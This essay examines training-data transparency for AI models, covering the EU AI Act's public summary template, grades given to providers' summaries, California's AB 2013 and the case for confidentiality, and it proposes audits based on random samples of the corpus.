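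Strict filtering or a refusal to crawl could give worse assistants to groups that have little text online, and this seems the hardest objection to answer. A Telugu speaker, for example, benefits when a developer collects more Telugu pages. The usual reply is that a group can want the technology and still want control over the data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected over 300 hours of labelled speech from volunteers in about ten days in 2018, built its own speech recognition and kept control of the recordings. But many languages have no such committed institution behind them, and for them a broad crawl may be the only text collection anyone will pay for.

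### What an outsider can check

Wilson and Caliskan could find a harm without seeing any training data, because they only needed access to the model to test how it responded to different names on a CV. Finding the cause is harder, because Mistral has given only a coarse description of its corpus and nobody outside the company can look up how the text describes people with those names. Birhane could audit the LAION dataset because its makers had published it.

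Developers used to disclose more about their training data. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's. Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) describes training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets.

How much access outsiders need to training data depends on what they want to know. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify the least disclosure needed for common aims. A written description can show whether the developer used varied sources. Checking whether a particular page is in the corpus requires the ability to query the corpus. Judging whether the data represent a population takes a large random sample or the whole corpus, and current laws don't require developers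 to disclose either.

Auditors looking for harm have to test a model's outputs even if they have full access to its training data. Shen and colleagues note that representative data are neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model, because developers can give some examples more weight or change the model's behaviour later in training.

### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

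Providers have to follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The notice presents the summary mainly as a help to people enforcing their rights, such as copyright holders, but it also hopes that companies will use it to judge how diverse the data are and that researchers will use it to study a model's limitations and risks. The template covers all stages of training and asks for three kinds of information:

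- general facts, including the amount of text, images, audio and video, and the languages
- sources, divided into public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else
- processing, limited to how the provider respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content

Providers report the amount of data in very broad ranges. For text, the options are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. C4, with 156 billion tokens, and the Olmo 3 mix, with 5.93 trillion, would fall in the same range. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the AI Office for choosing these ranges over the precise figures the organisation had proposed. Providers also don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, so a reader can't work out how much of a corpus comes from forums or is in Hindi.

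The most specific requirement is that a provider that runs its own crawler must list the top 10% of the domain names it crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small companies can list fewer. If pages came from a public dataset like Common Crawl, the provider only has to name the dataset, not the sites in it. Providers also have some room to write a general description instead of listing domains, because the template specifies names in the form "example.com" but the notice describes a list in "summarised narrative form".

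### Grading the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading these documents. Blankvoort and Pandit work at Birhane's lab, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the project. The method divides the template into 242 checks, with separate ones for the provider's name and its contact details. Each check earns 0, 0.5 or 1, and important information gets more weight. The method averages these scores into a transparency grade, which covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness grade, which covers how easily people can find and understand the document.

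In January 2026, researchers could find only four summaries, none from a leading laboratory. They also graded a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but did not have its title.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
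| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Phi-4's file answered a question about whether Microsoft had used public data by stating that the company follows the law on personal information.

The count was still four on 24 March, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI and Google had published only brief descriptions of their training data alongside their models. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) suspected that the large companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but nobody could enforce it. They argued that if small open-source teams could write a summary, well-funded laboratories could too.

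The grades measure the quality of the data summaries rather than the data itself. The graders had no access to most of the datasets, so a developer could earn an A for clearly describing a badly biased corpus. A high grade was easier for Bria AI because it used only licensed data, about which the template requires little information. The graders also treated optional fields as compulsory, so a poor grade doesn't prove that a provider broke the law. One person scored each summary and a second checked the scores with them, which is a weaker test of reliability than two people grading separately.

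### What the large providers have published

Many providers published their summaries just before or after enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) on 7 August. The lab later reported in *GPAI Training Transparency* that it had found 80 summaries and graded 64, and that it believed 46 more models needed one.

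The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family. The lab assigned the grades, and transparency is listed first.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
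| On the EU market from | 3 September 2026 | 23 July 2026 | November 2025 |
| Date of summary | 2 September 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 2 July 2026 |
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
| Period of crawling | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Only a knowledge cut-off, January 2025 |
| Websites crawled | Kinds of site | Kinds of site | Sectors, such as education and law |
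| Grades | C+ and D+ | C and D+ | C+ and C |

None of the three names any website that the company's crawler visited. OpenAI, for instance, mentions "community and general-interest sites" and "region-specific portals". In August the AI Accountability Lab had found no provider that named specific sites. It also complained that most providers who use Common Crawl don't state which monthly crawls they used.

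In the summaries, OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they used Common Crawl to train these models, and both report more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Anthropic discloses that part of its corpus comes from physical texts it acquired. OpenAI names three of its earlier models as sources of synthetic data, so errors in their output could have reached GPT-6 Astra unless OpenAI removed them.

The documents are nearly useless for studying bias. OpenAI describes its data as multilingual with "strong English coverage" but gives no share for any language. Nobody could tell from this description whether the corpus under-represents Telugu speakers, let alone how it describes nurses.

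The count of 46 missing summaries is open to dispute. The AI Accountability Lab includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but Google says its Gemini 3 Pro summary covers that model. The lab objects to summaries that cover a whole model family because they can hide differences in training. It also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI may not owe a separate summary if it built Sol from a model that already has one. The AI Office will decide such cases. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

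### California's law and the missing reasons

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, including sources, copyrighted and personal material, cleaning and synthetic data. The law prescribes no format and names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect the state's Attorney General to enforce it under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. They add that an honest disclosure can lead to a copyright suit that costs far more, so a developer may find it cheaper to disclose too little.

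Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even detailed dataset summaries would leave out the decisions that matter. They list what a dataset contains but not why its makers included it, and people who don't know the reasons can't contest them. Developers build datasets through improvised choices, then document them as if they had followed a tidy plan. As an example, Orr notes that companies don't explain how their web crawlers choose pages, though research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites.

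C4 provides good evidence for Orr's view. Its word list removed pages in African American English far more often than pages in White-aligned English. A summary could have described that step as "filtered for quality and safety", the phrase OpenAI uses about its own crawled data. Dodge and colleagues discovered the effect because Google's researchers had published the rule, which let others rerun it. Knowing the reasons for using the list would also have helped, since nobody had designed it for choosing training text. But stated reasons can be self-serving, and the list would have done the same damage if the reason for using it had been better. The rule and a sample of the deleted pages are more useful to an auditor than an explanation.

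### The case for confidentiality

Developers argue that their data choices are trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI has sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. According to Orr, xAI argues that the law breaches the Fifth Amendment by making it give up trade secrets, and the First by forcing it to speak. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that refusal on 18 November 2026, and that the court had not published a decision ten days later.

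Providers have a legitimate commercial reason to keep their data curation methods secret. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data improved training efficiency more than better model designs did, so a rival could gain a lot by copying those methods. The European Commission accepts this argument and protects the details of how providers curate their data. Publishing a whole corpus would also spread any personal information in it and might infringe copyright. A complete list of crawled sites could help someone plant falsehoods, since such an attack may need few documents.

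None of this justifies all the current secrecy. Developers could list the major websites they used without revealing the proportions or filters, which are probably the most valuable parts of the recipe. Auditors also don't need the whole corpus. A developer could show 100,000 randomly chosen documents to researchers bound by confidentiality. If 0.3% of the documents in the corpus were hateful, the researchers would find about 300 of them and could estimate the true share as between roughly 0.27% and 0.33%. For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents, that sample is about a thousandth of one percent. It would be too small for studying rare material. A language with 0.01% of the documents would supply only about ten, so questions about small groups would need a larger sample or a search of the full corpus.

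Someone would also have to make sure that the sample was random and came from the corpus the developer used. Without such checks, disclosures can be inaccurate, as happened with food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI disclosure. Shen and colleagues report that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random testing. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works are in the training data.
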